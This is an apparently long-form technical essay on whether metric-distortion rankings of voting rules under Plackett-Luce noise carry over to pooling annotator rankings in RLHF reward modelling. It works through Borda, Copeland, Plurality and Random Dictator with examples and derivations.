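# Do distortion rankings of voting rules under Plackett-Luce noise carry over to pooling annotator rankings in RLHF?

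## Voting rules, noisy rankings and preference training: what the question assumes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model after its initial training. Developers ask people, called annotators, to compare or rank several of the model's outputs, then train the model to write more of what the annotators preferred. Annotators often disagree, so their rankings must at some point be combined into a single judgment.

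Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. One measure it uses to compare voting rules is distortion. A rule's distortion is how much welfare a group can lose because the rule works from rankings, which record the order of people's preferences but not their strength. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Goyal and Sarmasarkar, 2024) recalculates the distortion of several well-known rules for voters who rank with some randomness, and this changes how the rules compare. The paper models the randomness with Plackett-Luce, which is closely related to the model that RLHF developers fit to annotators' comparisons. The question is whether the new order of the rules is also a useful guide to pooling annotators' rankings of a model's outputs.

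### How preference training works

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual pipeline, which starts from a reference policy, the model before preference training. A "policy" is a model treated as a set of probabilities over possible outputs for each prompt. Developers draw two outputs for the same prompt, and an annotator marks the better one. Some developers instead ask for a ranking of K outputs, which they usually split into pairs, so a ranking of four outputs yields six comparisons.

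Developers next fit a reward model, which gives each output a single score, r. They do this by minimising the total penalty over all the recorded comparisons, which pushes the scores towards those that best account for the comparisons taken together. Where an annotator preferred output x to output y, the penalty is log(1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))). This is 0.31 if the model scores x one point above y, and 1.31 if it scores x one point below.

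In the last step, developers train the policy to earn a high reward while staying close to the reference policy. They maximise the average reward minus λ times the policy's Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In the ideal solution, the new probability of an output is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/λ), where r is the output's reward. Suppose the reference policy writes output P 90% of the time and output Q 10% of the time, Q's reward is two points higher, and λ is 1. After training, Q's share rises to about 45%, which is still less than P's. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, replace the penalty with a hard cap on the divergence and show that the two versions are equivalent. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains the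 policy on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

This procedure does not record which annotator preferred what. The method assumes one underlying reward that all annotators perceive with some error, which is reasonable for many prompts. If four people say a piece of code runs and one says it does not, the fifth has probably made a mistake. The assumption is much less reasonable for a prompt about how bluntly to deliver bad news, where two annotators can disagree and each be right about what they want. Fitting one score to both of them produces the preferences of what Gölz and colleagues call a "mythical" user, who best explains the pooled data but may not resemble any of the annotators.

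*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers who do this are already aggregating preferences in a way that is hard to inspect, and that they should choose the aggregation method deliberately. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) says that preference training has to extend people's judgments to outputs nobody has rated and combine the judgments of people who disagree. It says RLHF research has concentrated almost entirely on the first task.

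### Four voting rules on five ballots

The choice of method matters even in small cases. Suppose five annotators rank three outputs. Three rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and the other two rank them B, C, A. In head-to-head contests, A beats both B and C by 3 votes to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 0.

*Plurality* chooses the candidate that the most voters rank first, which here is A. *Random Dictator* draws one voter at random and takes that voter's first choice, so it picks A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. *Copeland* chooses the candidate that wins the most pairwise majority contests, which is A because it wins both of its contests. *Borda* adds up each candidate's votes across all its pairwise contests and chooses the candidate with the highest total, which is B.

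| Output | First places | Contests won | Borda points | Chance under Random Dictator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Borda and Copeland choose different winners here because Copeland ignores margins. Under Copeland, A's two narrow wins count for more than B's one unanimous win, whereas Borda gives B credit for all five votes over C. Plurality and Random Dictator use only the first choice on each ballot. Conitzer and colleagues give a larger example, with 23 ballots over three candidates, in which Borda and two other established methods each put a different candidate first.

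The five annotators' rankings don't determine which output is worth more to the group. Three annotators prefer A and two prefer B, but those rankings are consistent with different values. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the three value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while the two value A at 0.1 and B at 0.9. Then A is worth 2.0 to the group and B is worth 3.3. If the three instead value A at 1 and B at 0.1, while the two value A at 0.5 and B at 0.6, A is worth 4.0 and B is worth 1.5.

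### Distortion, with distances and with utilities

A voting rule working from ballots alone will therefore sometimes pick the wrong candidate. Distortion measures how bad that choice can be in the worst case. It is the largest possible ratio between the welfare of the best candidate and the welfare of the one chosen, across every set of ballots and every set of underlying preferences that could have produced them. When preferences take the form of costs, the ratio is the chosen candidate's cost over the lowest available cost. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule never errs. For a rule that involves chance, the calculation uses the average welfare or cost of the candidate chosen.

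The answer depends heavily on which underlying preferences count as possible. *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences* (Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl, 2015) started the line of work known as metric distortion, in which voters and candidates are points in a common space and a voter's cost for a candidate is the distance between them. The distances only have to satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that going directly from one point to another is never longer than going through a third.

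Their basic example has 100 voters and two candidates, X and W, placed 2 units apart. Fifty voters are at X. The other fifty are 0.99 from W and 1.01 from X, so they vote for W and the vote is tied. If the rule breaks the tie in favour of W, the total distance from the voters to the winner is 50 × 2 + 50 × 0.99 = 149.5. For X it would have been 50 × 1.01 = 50.5. The ratio is 2.96, and it approaches 3 as the second group moves towards the midpoint. Nothing in the tied ballots favours X, so no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 3. A coin toss between the candidates does better here, with an average total distance of 100 and a ratio just under 2.

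The second version drops the geometry. Each voter has a utility between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and these utilities can take any values in that range. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this version with another tied vote. Of 100 voters, fifty rank a above b but are nearly indifferent, with utility of about 0.5 for each. The other fifty strongly prefer b, with utility 1 for b and 0 for a. Choosing a yields total welfare of about 25, while choosing b yields about 75.

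The ratio is again 3, but this time nothing keeps it from growing. If the first group's utilities drop from 0.5 to 0.01, the welfare of a falls to 0.5 while that of b stays above 50, a ratio of more than 100. Distances rule this out because a voter who prefers W to X must be at least half as far from X as W is, so voters who choose the wrong candidate can't be arbitrarily close to the right one. This constraint separates *metric distortion* from *utilitarian distortion*, in which utilities don't have to come from distances.

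### Rankings with noise in them

Both examples depend on voters who are almost indifferent but vote for their preferred candidate as consistently as everyone else. Real people with a weak preference sometimes vote against it. The Plackett-Luce model describes this by assigning each candidate a strength for each voter and building the voter's ranking from the top down. A random draw fills first place, with probabilities proportional to the strengths, then a second draw fills second place from the remaining candidates, and so on.

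In the metric setting, Goyal and Sarmasarkar set strength equal to distance to the power −θ, where a higher θ means less noise. Take a voter at distances 1, 2 and 4 from candidates A, B and C, with θ = 2. The strengths are 1, 1/4 and 1/16, or 16, 4 and 1 after multiplying by 16. A takes first place with probability 16/21, about 0.76. If A is first, B beats C for second place with probability 4/5. The voter therefore submits the ranking A, B, C with probability 16/21 × 4/5, about 0.61. The other 39% of the time, the ballot puts at least one pair of candidates in the wrong order relative to their true distances.

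A finishes above B in three of the six possible rankings: A, B, C (probability 64/105); A, C, B (16/105); and C, A, B (4/105). These probabilities add up to 84/105, or 0.8, which is exactly 16/(16 + 4), the strength of A divided by the combined strengths of A and B. This is because the first draw of either A or B settles their order, with odds of 16 to 4 in favor of A, and drawing C before then doesn't change those odds. So in any Plackett-Luce ranking, x beats y with probability strength(x) / (strength(x) + strength(y)), however many other candidates there are. This pairwise formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

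Reward models also use the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss that developers minimise is the negative log-likelihood of Bradley-Terry comparisons in which an output's strength is e to the power of its reward. Studies of utilitarian distortion model individual people's choices in the same way, with strength equal to e to the power of β times utility, where a higher β means less noise. With β = 5, someone whose utilities for two outputs are 0.9 and 0.6 picks the better one about 82% of the time.

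When strengths are powers of distance, the odds depend only on the ratio of the distances, so doubling every distance changes nothing. Goyal and Sarmasarkar wanted that property and rejected the exponential form because it lacks it. A voter far from every candidate therefore votes almost at random. With θ = 2 and candidates at distances 101 and 102, for example, the nearer one wins only 50.5% of the time. When strengths are exponentials of utility, the odds depend on the difference in utility, so a gap of 0.3 produces the same odds at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

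### The classical values, and why they looked odd

The metric distortion of the four rules without noise has been known for about a decade. It is 3 for Random Dictator, 5 for Copeland, and 2m − 1 for Plurality and Borda, where m is the number of candidates, which gives 99 for fifty candidates.

Most of these numbers follow from one short calculation, essentially due to Anshelevich and colleagues. Suppose the rule chooses W although X has the smallest average distance from the voters. Let D be the distance between W and X, and let p be the share of voters who rank W above X. Each of those voters is at least D/2 from X, so the average distance to X is at least pD/2. Each remaining voter is at most D farther from W than from X, so the average distance to W exceeds the average distance to X by at most (1 − p)D. The ratio of W's average distance to X's is therefore at most 1 + 2(1 − p)/p.

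The bound now depends on how small p can be. If W beats X in a majority contest, p is at least one half and the ratio is at most 3. A Plurality winner might be ranked first by only one voter in m, and it's possible that no one else ranks it above X. Then p = 1/m and the bound is 2m − 1. Borda is no better in the worst case, because one voter who ranks W first and X last gives W a lead of m − 1 points, enough to cancel m − 1 voters who each rank X just above W. A Copeland winner may lose to X directly, but then it must beat some candidate Y that beats X. Applying the bound of 3 twice gives a ratio of at most 9, and a more careful analysis lowers that to 5.

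Random Dictator needs a different argument. Any voter's favourite is at least as near to that voter as X is. Another voter's distance to this favourite is no longer than the route through X and the first voter, which is at most their own distance to X plus twice the first voter's distance to X. Averaged over all pairs of voters, the distance is at most three times the average distance to X. Anshelevich and Postl (2015), in *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences*, give the exact figure as 3 − 2/n for n voters.

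So a rule that uses only the top choice on a single ballot has a better guarantee than Copeland, which compares every pair of candidates and always elects one that beats all the others if such a candidate exists. Goyal and Sarmasarkar cite this comparison as an example of the theory conflicting with ordinary intuitions about voting. The tie between Borda and Plurality is about as counterintuitive, since Borda uses much more of each ballot.

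In the two-candidate example, the trouble seems to come from giving fifty voters who barely preferred W as much weight as fifty who stood at X. If everyone votes with Plackett-Luce noise at θ = 2, each voter in the first group picks W with a probability of only 0.51, while the voters at X still always pick X. X then receives 74.5 votes out of 100 on average, and in a large electorate any majority rule will elect X. Random Dictator still chooses W about a quarter of the time. Noise makes weak preferences partly cancel out, which helps a rule that counts many votes but not one that draws a single ballot. Goyal and Sarmasarkar's theorems show that the classical order reverses, with Copeland's distortion at most 2 for θ = 2 while Random Dictator's grows with the number of candidates.

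None of the four rules is the best available in the noiseless theory. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah (2020), in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture*, constructed a deterministic rule with a metric distortion of 3, the lowest a deterministic rule can achieve. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, reached 2.1248 with randomized rules, for which the proven lower bound is 2.11264.

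Ye (2026) recounts in *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* that no rule using only pooled pairwise tallies, such as Copeland or Borda, can guarantee a distortion below 3. Cai and colleagues achieve 7/3 with a rule that uses only how often each candidate is the favourite within a group of three. RLHF pipelines usually break annotators' rankings into pairs, which discards that information.

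### Two questions in one

Whether the distortion ranking of voting rules under Plackett-Luce noise carries over to RLHF is two questions, which could have different answers.

One assumption is that the order of the rules stays the same when preferences no longer come from distances between voters and candidates. There is reason to doubt this even without noise. The survey by Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues reports that when each voter's utilities need only sum to 1, Plurality's distortion grows with the square of the number of candidates, which is the best any deterministic rule can do, while Borda's is unbounded. Borda can elect a candidate whom everyone ranks second and nobody values. The two rules therefore differ greatly in distortion here, although they tie in the metric model. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), most work joining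 alignment to social choice treats the alternatives as unstructured and does not use distances. If annotators' preferences don't reflect distances either, the metric theorems may be correct but tell us little about them.

The other question is about the data. In an election, a fixed set of voters ranks a fixed list of candidates, and one candidate wins. Dai and Fleisig describe how RLHF differs. The possible outputs are unlimited, and annotators see only a sample. Each annotator judges a small part of that sample, few annotators judge each output, and the annotators may not represent the model's users. The result is a scoring function that must work on outputs nobody has judged, so there is no winner in the ordinary sense. Halpern and colleagues add that the policy trained on those scores is what finally matters, and it can lack the scores' good properties.

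For these reasons, Dai and Fleisig doubt that distortion can be applied to RLHF in its original form. They argue that a worst case over hidden utilities makes sense when the alternatives are finite, the ballots cover nearly all of them and people report without noise. They suggest using expected welfare instead, averaged over the randomness in people's answers. Goyal and Sarmasarkar's model includes that randomness but otherwise keeps the election setting. Every voter ranks all m candidates, and the main comparisons hold as the number of voters n goes to infinity.

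## How the four rules rank when voters are noisy points in a metric space

Goyal and Sarmasarkar keep the metric setting and change only how voters fill in their ballots. Each voter independently draws a random ranking, with probabilities that depend on that voter's distances to the candidates. Because noise can produce almost any ballot, the ballots no longer rule out arrangements of voters and candidates. Distortion therefore becomes the largest ratio, over all arrangements, of the winner's expected cost to the lowest cost of any candidate.

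### Three conditions on the noise

The results depend on how a voter's chance of ranking one candidate above another changes with distance, and Goyal and Sarmasarkar require this relationship to have three properties. Scale-freeness means that multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the chance unchanged. Noiseless distortion is already scale-free, because such scaling changes neither the rankings nor the ratio of costs. Independence of other candidates means that the chance depends only on the voter's distances to the two candidates being compared. Strict monotonicity means that moving one of the two farther away always raises the other's chance of being ranked higher.

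The Mallows model, another common model of noisy rankings, fails two of these conditions. It makes a swap between two candidates less likely the more places apart they are in the voter's true ranking. Adding candidates between the two therefore changes the odds of a swap, and moving a candidate farther from the voter has no effect until it drops a place.

In a Plackett-Luce ranking, the odds between two candidates are the ratio of their strengths, so independence of other candidates holds. Let s(d) be the strength of a candidate at distance d. Scale-freeness requires s(κd)/s(κ) = s(d)/s(1) for every positive number κ, and the only continuous functions with that property are powers of d, up to a constant factor. Monotonicity makes the power negative, which gives d^−θ.

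The more familiar choice, e^−d, fails the first condition. With candidates at distances 1 and 2, a voter prefers the nearer one 73% of the time. Doubling both distances raises this to 88%, although only the unit of measurement has changed. With d^−2, the figure is 80% in both cases.

A higher θ makes ballots more reliable. When one candidate is twice as far away as another, a voter ranks the farther one higher 30% of the time at θ = 1.2, 20% at θ = 2 and 6% at θ = 4. The theorems assume θ > 1. A voter at exactly the same point as a candidate always ranks that candidate first, so some voters in the examples below make no mistakes about their favourite.

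Goyal and Sarmasarkar concede that independence of other candidates is restrictive and may not hold in real data. They assume it because it lets them analyse a random ranking one pair at a time. Whether annotators meet the three conditions is a separate empirical question.

### The new bounds

The main results hold for a fixed number of candidates as the number of voters goes to infinity. In this limit, the share of voters who prefer one candidate to another converges to its expected value, so the outcome of a pairwise contest is random only if the expected vote is exactly tied.

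| Rule | Distortion without noise | Distortion with Plackett-Luce noise, large election |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 5 | At most a constant, which is 2 at θ = 2 |
| Borda | 2m − 1 | Grows as m^(1 − 2/θ) for θ > 2; bounded for θ ≤ 2 |
| Random Dictator | 3 | At least 1 + (m − 1)^(1/θ)/2 |
| Plurality | 2m − 1 | Grows in proportion to m |

The noiseless figures make the two rules that use only first choices look better than they are. Random Dictator's distortion of 3 matches the best that any deterministic rule can achieve, as *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) points out. Without noise, Plurality has the best guarantee of any deterministic rule that uses only first choices. *Deterministic Metric Distortion of Top-2 Voting* (2026) credits David Kempe with a proof that a deterministic rule using only each voter's top k choices has a distortion of at least (2m − k)/k,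 which for k = 1 equals Plurality's 2m − 1.

### Copeland: a misleading majority costs more

In a noiseless majority vote between the best candidate, X, and a worse candidate, W, one unit away, W can win only if its total distance from the voters is at most 3 times X's. In *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond*, Charikar, Tan and colleagues (2025) treat this threshold as critical for the whole subject. The tied election described earlier comes close to the threshold. Its voters near the midpoint are each about half a unit from X and give W a full vote, so W gains about 2 votes per unit of distance between voters and X.

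Noise makes such votes much less useful to W. At θ = 2, a voter on the line from X to W, at distance x from X, votes for W with probability x²/(x² + (1 − x)²). At the midpoint this is one half, so W now gains only 1 expected vote per unit of distance from X. The rate rises as the voter moves towards W until x is about 0.71, where the voter backs W 85% of the time. Past that point, the distance from X grows proportionally faster than the probability of a vote for W. The maximum rate, v, is 1.21 at θ = 2 and 1.42 at θ = 4, and it approaches 2 as the noise disappears.

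To win, W needs half of the expected votes, so the voters' average distance from X must be at least 1/(2v), which is 0.41 at θ = 2. If every voter lies between the two candidates, the average distance to W is then at most 0.59, and the ratio of the average distance to W to the average distance to X is at most √2, about 1.41. An electorate with 41% of its voters at X and the other 59% located 0.71 units from X reaches this bound. W can win such an election only with the support of voters who are close to W, which limits the harm.

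Goyal and Sarmasarkar solve the general problem, with voters anywhere in the space, and call the worst ratio Δ. They find that Δ is √2 at θ = 2 and 1.84 at θ = 4. When ballots are noisier, the worst arrangement puts some voters on the far side of X, where they vote almost at random and give W some support. This raises Δ only slightly, to 1.46 at θ = 1.2.

The two-step argument for Copeland then works as it did without noise, with Δ in place of 3. If the winner W beats X directly, its total distance from the voters is at most Δ times that of X. If W beats X only through a third candidate, the factor is at most Δ². Since Δ is never below 1, Copeland's distortion is at most Δ², which is 2 at θ = 2 and 3.39 at θ = 4. This bound does not depend on the number of candidates, because the path from W to X never has more than two steps.

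This upper bound is probably too high, because the same voters decide both contests and an arrangement that is worst for one need not be worst for the other. The formula exceeds 5, Copeland's distortion without noise, when θ is above about 8, and it tends to 9 as noise disappears. Goyal and Sarmasarkar set up the joint problem with three candidates but do not solve it. They do prove that no ordinary deterministic rule has a distortion below Δ, even with two candidates, so Copeland's true distortion at θ = 2 lies between 1.41 and 2.

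Even if the upper bound is tight, the improvement over the noiseless case is large. Charikar and colleagues prove that without noise, no deterministic rule using only pairwise tallies can guarantee distortion below 3.1128, and their best rule guarantees 3.9312. Unmodified Copeland does better than both at θ = 2.

### Random Dictator: one voter and many long shots

Random Dictator fails for a different reason, which an example with one outlying voter shows. Candidate X is at position 0 on a line, and the other 100 candidates are at position 1. Every voter is at 0 except one, who is at 0.1. X's total distance from the voters is 0.1, while any other candidate's is nearly n, the number of voters.

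When θ = 2, X has a strength of 100 for the stray voter, and each distant candidate has a strength of 1/0.81, or 1.23. In a direct comparison, the voter prefers any given distant candidate to X only about 1.2% of the time. But the 100 distant candidates have a combined strength of 123, so one of them takes first place on this voter's ballot 55% of the time.

The rule draws the stray voter with probability 1/n. When it does and that voter has picked a distant candidate, the cost is about n/0.1, or 10n, times the optimum. The factors of n cancel, so the expected ratio is about 1 + 0.55 × 10, or 6.5.

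Without noise, a voter at 0.1 would always choose X, and the ratio would be 1. The stray voter would have to be at the midpoint or beyond to choose wrongly, which gives the noiseless ratio of 3. Noise lets a voter much nearer to X make the same mistake, and the closer everyone is to X, the more a mistake raises the ratio. Adding candidates at position 1 lets the stray voter move closer to X without becoming less likely to err. Placing the voter at (m − 1)^(−1/θ) gives the bound in the table.

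More noise (lower θ) makes this worse. With 101 candidates, the bound rises from 2.6 at θ = 4 to 6 at θ = 2 and 24 at θ = 1.2. Over the same range, Copeland's upper bound falls from 3.4 to 2 and then rises only to 2.1.

### Borda: decoys that stop working

Borda uses the whole ranking, so candidates who should not win can still affect the result. Each irrelevant candidate that a voter places between W and X adds a point to the gap between the scores that voter gives them. Goyal and Sarmasarkar use this effect in an example with four locations.

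Suppose W is one unit from X, and 100 decoys share a point 3 units from X. Most voters are at X. The rest are at a point L, which is 3 units from X, 3 units from the decoys and 2 units from W. Without noise, a voter at X ranks X first and W second, so X gains one point on W. A voter at L ranks W first and may rank X last, because X and the decoys are equally far from L. That ballot gives W 101 more points than X. If 1% of the voters are at L and rank X last, W outscores X, although the average voter is 34 times as far from W as from X.

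Noise at θ = 4 weakens the trick at both locations. A voter at L now ranks X above each decoy half the time, which cuts W's average lead on that ballot from 101 points to about 34. Voters at X sometimes rank a decoy above W but never above X, so X's average lead on their ballots grows from 1 point to 2.2. W now needs 6.1% of all voters to be at L to win, and their distance from X adds to X's cost, so the ratio drops from 34 to 5.8.

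At θ = 2, W leads by about 20 points at L, and X leads by about 11 points at X. W needs 36% of the voters to be at L to win, and the ratio is 1.3. The other rules don't have this problem at either noise level. Plurality and Copeland both elect X because it has far more first places than any rival and wins its pairwise contests easily.

How the damage grows with m depends on how far away the decoys can be. When the decoys and L are t units from X, the small chance that a decoy finishes above W on the ballot of a voter at X falls as t^−θ. But distance also weakens W's advantage at L, because voters there are nearly equally far from W, X and the decoys. That advantage falls only as 1/t. The best compromise for someone trying to defeat X is to set t at about m^(1/θ). The share of voters needed at L is then proportional to m^(1/θ − 1). X's average distance from the voters is that share times t,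 so the ratio is proportional to m^(1 − 2/θ).

At θ = 2 the exponent is zero, so adding more decoys doesn't raise the ratio. With 10,000 decoys placed 10 units away, the ratio is about 53 at θ = 4 but only 1.4 at θ = 2.

Goyal and Sarmasarkar also prove that no other arrangement produces faster growth. If a candidate's cost exceeds the optimum by more than this order, its expected Borda score is lower than some other candidate's by a margin proportional to the number of voters, n. Such a candidate is therefore very unlikely to win when n is large enough. The n required depends on the number of candidates, m, because in their proof the candidate's chance of winning shrinks as n/m² grows. With a hundred candidates, the limit is a safe description only when there are well over 10,000 voters.

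### Plurality: vote splitting without mistakes

Plurality gains least from noise because its worst failure involves no voter mistakes. A simplified form of Goyal and Sarmasarkar's construction puts 100 nearly identical good candidates in a tight cluster and W alone, one unit away. In this example, 1.1% of the voters stand exactly at W, and the rest are split equally among the exact positions of the good candidates. Each good candidate receives 0.989% of the first places, so W wins with 1.1%.

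The average distance to W is 0.989, compared with about 0.011 for any candidate in the cluster, so the winner's average distance is about 90 times that of a clustered candidate. Every ballot correctly names that voter's favourite, whatever θ is. The ratio approaches m − 1 as W's share falls towards 1/m, and a larger electorate makes the wrong result more certain. Copeland avoids the problem because it compares W with the clustered candidates one at a time, and W loses each contest by about 99 to 1.

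Plurality Veto, a deterministic rule that achieves the optimal distortion of 3 without noise, also degrades under noise, where its distortion grows at least as fast as m^(1/(θ + 1)). The rule gives each candidate a point for every first place, then lets voters take turns removing a point from their least favourite candidate still in the running. Shah reports in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* that a randomised variant makes up half of the 5/2 rule that Ye and another researcher found independently. Plurality Veto's decline shows that good performance on exact rankings does not guarantee good performance on noisy ones. Goyal and Sarmasarkar leave open which rule is best under Plackett-Luce noise.

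### Exact Plackett-Luce and adversarial ballots

Some of the theorems cover a broader model than Plackett-Luce. This model fixes only the probability that a voter ranks one candidate above another, and an adversary may choose any random ballots consistent with those probabilities. This makes rules that depend on first places more vulnerable, but it doesn't help the adversary against Copeland or Borda. Those two rules use only pairwise tallies, which in a large election converge to the same values whichever ballots the adversary chooses.

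Suppose the stray voter ranks each of the 100 distant candidates above X with probability 1/100, so that on average one of them finishes above X. Under Plackett-Luce, some ballots put several distant candidates above X, so others must put none above it. An adversary can instead have the voter always put one randomly chosen distant candidate first and X second. Each distant candidate still beats X with probability 1/100, but X is never first. At θ = 2, this raises the lower bound for Random Dictator from 6.5 to about 12.

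Goyal and Sarmasarkar find that Plurality's exact distortion in large elections under the adversarial model is mv − 1. At θ = 2 with 101 candidates, this is about 121, compared with 201 without noise. Under exact Plackett-Luce ballots, the distortion is at most that high, and vote splitting alone raises it to about 100. Noise therefore makes Plurality's distortion grow somewhat more slowly, but the growth is still linear in the number of candidates.

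### How firm the new order is

The bounds rank the four rules more clearly when the number of candidates, m, is very large than when it is typical of most elections. The comparisons below are calculated from the published bounds and constructions, and the paper does not state them as theorems.

Copeland provably beats Random Dictator when its ceiling is lower than Random Dictator's lower bound. With the simplified bound, 1 + (m − 1)^(1/θ)/2, this happens from 6 candidates at θ = 2. At θ = 4, it takes more than 500. But the simplification gives away a good deal. Before simplifying, Goyal and Sarmasarkar's own example, with the stray voter at position t, has a distortion of

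1 + (m − 1)t^(θ − 1) / ((1 − t)^θ + (m − 1)t^θ).

At θ = 2, this becomes (3 + √m)/2 with the best choice of t, which is 2.2 even with two candidates. The table shows the smallest number of candidates at which each version separates the rules under exact Plackett-Luce noise.

| θ | Copeland's ceiling | Candidates needed, simplified bound | Candidates needed, full expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 6 | 2 |
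| 3 | 2.78 | 46 | 9 |
| 4 | 3.39 | 522 | 62 |

So at θ = 2 Copeland has the better guarantee for any number of candidates, while at θ = 4 the proof needs several dozen candidates. With fewer than the proof needs, Copeland may still be better, since its upper bound is loose, but the bounds don't prove it. With little noise and few candidates, the classical order could well still hold.

Random Dictator is harder to rank against the other two rules from the paper. Its published upper bound, 1 + (m − 1)v, is linear in m, so that bound alone would allow it to be as bad as Plurality. Its lower bound grows as m^(1/θ), which shows that Borda's distortion grows more slowly when θ is below 3, because 1 − 2/θ is then smaller than 1/θ. When θ is above 3, the published bounds don't determine whether Borda or Random Dictator has lower distortion.

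A short argument not in the paper gives a tighter ceiling. Let P be the chance that a voter at distance b from X ranks another candidate, at distance y, first. P is at most the chance that the voter ranks that candidate above X, which is less than (b/y)^θ. So y is at most b × P^(−1/θ), and the candidate adds at most b × P^(1 − 1/θ) to the expected distance between the voter and their first choice. The chances for the m − 1 candidates other than X add up to at most 1. The sum of these bounds is therefore greatest when the chances are equal, and it is then b × (m − 1)^(1/θ).

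The distance from any other voter to that first choice is at most the length of the route through X and then the voter who made it. Averaging this length over all pairs of voters gives a distortion of at most 2 + (m − 1)^(1/θ). This bound also holds for adversarial ballots, and it tends to the correct value of 3 as the noise disappears. At θ = 2 with 101 candidates, Random Dictator's distortion under Plackett-Luce is therefore between 6.5 and 12, far below Plurality's 100 or more.

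Above θ = 3, Random Dictator therefore also has lower distortion than Borda when there are enough candidates. At θ = 4, Random Dictator's distortion grows as the fourth root of m, while Borda's grows as the square root. In the election with 100 decoys, Borda's distortion is already at least 5.8, and Random Dictator's is at most 5.2.

Goyal and Sarmasarkar present their results as support for the practitioner's view that Borda is a reasonable rule and Random Dictator a poor one. The growth rates support that view only for θ below 3. Above 3, where ballots are more accurate, Random Dictator still has a better worst case than Borda, much as it does without noise, even though it discards almost all the information in the ballots.

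For θ above 2, Borda's distortion grows without limit and Copeland's does not, so Copeland is better once there are enough candidates. When ballots are noisier, with θ of 2 or less, both are bounded, but Goyal and Sarmasarkar don't calculate Borda's constant, so it could be above or below Copeland's. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) describes Copeland as significantly better than Borda in metric distortion, and contrasts this with utilities, where the two have identical upper bounds. For θ of 2 or less, the metric bounds don't show which rule is better either.

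These results all concern the worst arrangement of voters and candidates, and distortion can be much lower in typical elections. *The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions* (Frank and Lederer, 2025) finds that every reasonable randomised rule has an expected metric distortion close to 2 when there are many voters and every ranking is equally likely.

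## Which voting rule a pooled training signal implements

RLHF developers usually choose a voting rule implicitly, because their loss function and their way of recording annotators' answers determine how the annotators' preferences combine. The table shows what five pipelines do with the rankings from the earlier example, in which three annotators rank the outputs A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A.

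| Training signal | Voting rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every vote on every pair, Bradley-Terry loss | Borda | B first |
| One majority label per pair, Bradley-Terry loss | Copeland | A first |
| Fine-tuning on each annotator's favourite output | Random Dictator | A 60%, B 40% |
| The most likely output of that fine-tuned policy | Plurality | A |
| Whole rankings, Plackett-Luce loss | None of the four | B first |

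The first two rows are published results, and the other three are short derivations. All of them assume plentiful data that covers every pair equally, and a model that can give each output any reward or probability.

### Why the standard loss gives Borda

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons orders outputs by their Borda scores. Let p(x, y) be the share of annotators who prefer x to y, and let σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), so that the model predicts that x beats y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)). If r(x) rises slightly, the total penalty changes at a rate proportional to the sum of σ(r(x) − r(y)) − p(x, y) over all the other outputs y. At the minimum this rate is zero for every output, so

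Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ p(x, y), with both sums over the outputs y other than x.

The right-hand side is x's Borda score divided by the number of annotators, and the left-hand side is the model's prediction of it. The fitted model therefore matches each output's average win rate exactly, although its predicted win rate for every individual pair may be wrong.

To show that the rewards follow the same order, we add one half to both sides for a comparison of x with itself. The left-hand side becomes f(r(x)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(y)) over all outputs y. Since f is the same for every x and increases with t, the output with the higher Borda score must have the higher reward.

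For the five annotators, the fitted rewards are 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B, with C's reward set to 0 because only the differences between rewards matter.

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

In both columns, the average win rates are 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C, matching their Borda scores of 6, 7 and 2 out of 10. The model wrongly predicts that B beats A, because B's unanimous win over C raises the single reward the model uses to compare B with every opponent.

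Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament rankings. They also prove a more general version, in which developers draw both outputs of a pair independently from the same distribution. An output's Borda score is then its win rate against a random draw from that distribution.

Whether B should come first is disputed. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use the same five ballots, with colours as the candidates, and call the result counterintuitive because most people prefer another colour to the winner. Halpern and colleagues say Borda favours broadly acceptable outputs over those with a narrower majority behind them, and note the classic complaint that this rewards blandness.

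Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which Borda rejects the option that has both majority support and the highest total utility. Option a has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest, option b has a value of 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and option c has a value of 2 for everyone. Option a has the highest average value, at 6 compared with 2.8 for b and 2 for c, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. Yet b has the highest Borda score because 90% prefer it to c. The fitted order does match average utility if individual departures from the average behave like independent noise with the same distribution for every output.

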